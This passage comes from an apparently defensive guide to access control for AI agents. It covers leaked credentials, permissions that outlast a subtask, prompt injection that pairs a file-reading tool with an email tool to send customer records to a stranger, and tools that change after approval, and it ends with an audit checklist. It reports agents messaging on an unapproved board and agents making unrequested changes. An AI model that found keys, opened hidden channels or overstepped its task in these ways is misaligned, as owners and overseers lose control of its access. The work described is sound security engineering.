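Credentials are the other common way to bypass the table. An agent that can read a file containing a password or API key, and can reach the network, has a fourth route to a capability. CapScope doesn't prevent agents from reading such files. It limits what the file-reading tool can read, but agents may also use search commands such as `grep`, which can look outside those limits. A runner that should see only the tests could therefore find a key elsewhere on the disk.

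A builder can avoid much of this by keeping the key inside a tool. For example, when the agent asks the tool to fetch the week's sales figures, the tool adds the key and contacts the server. The agent never sees the key, so it can't pass it on. Exposing one of AgentCap's tokens is also less dangerous than exposing an ordinary key, since the gateway checks which agent is presenting the token.

In AgentCap, a message between agents never carries permission to use anything, so a sub-agent that receives one still needs its own token. But the text of the message can still contain a password or an instruction. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved. An auditor therefore has to look for channels the agents could find or make, as well as those the builder set up.

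### Permissions that outlast the subtask

An agent often needs a file for only a few minutes but keeps access to it for the rest of the day. If it later reads a prompt injection, the attacker can use that access. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority, and PORTICO removes it by tying each temporary permission to one part of the task.

In the main example, a programmer wants an agent to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`:

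1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It asks for the second file. The programmer's written description of the task allows this, so PORTICO adds a handle to the agent's table.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The handle works like a caretaker that the host switches off at a set moment. The agent can't keep the handle active or cancel it by making claims about whether the work is finished. PORTICO relies on events it can observe itself, such as the results of tests it started.

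Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical version that never cancelled anything. When agents later tried to read a file again, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10. PORTICO also blocked attempts to write through an old handle in all six further cases, while the other version blocked none. These results are close to what the two designs guarantee by definition. They show that the cancellation works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice.

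On one group of coding tasks, agents with a fixed list of permissions completed 180 of 185 runs, while agents under PORTICO completed 161. When agents had no way to request more access, only 21% of runs succeeded, so most of the successes under PORTICO depended on temporary grants. In a smaller set of 42 tests on real projects, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 under a version that didn't cancel permissions. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent either had no approved way to get them back or didn't ask.

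If an agent can make several calls at once, PORTICO may approve a write just before the tests pass, and the write may happen after the cancellation. The host therefore has to check the handle again immediately before the file changes.

Restoring a saved session can also bring back cancelled permissions. If someone saves an agent on Monday, cancels a permission on Tuesday and restores the agent on Wednesday, a host that doesn't check for changes will restore Monday's permissions. Zhang's runtime compares the saved permissions with the current ones and keeps only what both allow.

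### Misuse of access that the agent should have

Suppose an agent needs two tools for its job, one that reads files and one that sends email, and an attacker injects an instruction to email the customer records to a stranger. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) uses this pair of tools to illustrate how an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The agent acquired every reference it uses by a proper route, so the rule about routes does not forbid sending the email.

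TACIT can stop the email if the records are in its wrapper. AgentCap can stop it if the policy marks the recipient as sensitive or forbids holding both tools. Forbidding the pair would also stop the agent from doing its job, so the owner would have to split the work between two agents and examine what passes from one to the other. None of these systems can distinguish a repair from a backdoor when the agent makes a permitted edit to a permitted file, so someone has to read or test the edit.

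Agents can overstep even when no attacker is involved. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents did well-meant things that nobody had asked for, at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers among the 39 in his survey deals with this. Narrow grants should help, because an agent can't tidy up a folder it can't write to, but they don't prevent unrequested changes inside the folder where it is supposed to work.

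A tool can also change after the user has approved it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Whoever runs such a service can change what its tools do at any time. The agent's reference and the list of its permissions stay the same, but using the tool may have completely different effects. An auditor who has read a tool's code should record the version and have the host refuse any other.

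### A checklist for auditing an agent

1. Draw one point for each agent that has its own table of permissions. Merge agents that share a table, a process or a login.
2. Start each agent and list what it can use before it has done any work. Include environment variables, saved logins and anything the host supplies by default.
3. Find out what decides the grants. If it is a language model, list everything it reads before it decides, and check whether an outsider can edit any of it.
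4. Have an agent start a sub-agent and request something that the agent may not pass on. The host should refuse, and the refusal should appear in a log.
5. Read what each tool can return. Draw an arrow for every handle, key or link that gives the agent access to something new.
6. For each permitted command, run a harmless test program through it that tries to open a file outside the project and connect to the internet. Both attempts should fail.
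7. Search everything the agents can read for passwords and keys, including logs and old messages. Move the ones you find into tools, and replace any that an agent may already have seen.
8. Finish a subtask and try to use its permissions again. Then restore an older saved session and repeat the attempt.
9. Look at how users approve requests. Check who chooses the target, whether text from the model can pass for an approval, and whether anything runs before the user answers.
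10. For each agent, write down the private data it can read and the ways it can send data out, including through other agents. If it has both, find the check that stands between them and read its code.
11. Record the version of every tool and model. When one changes, repeat the steps that depended on it.
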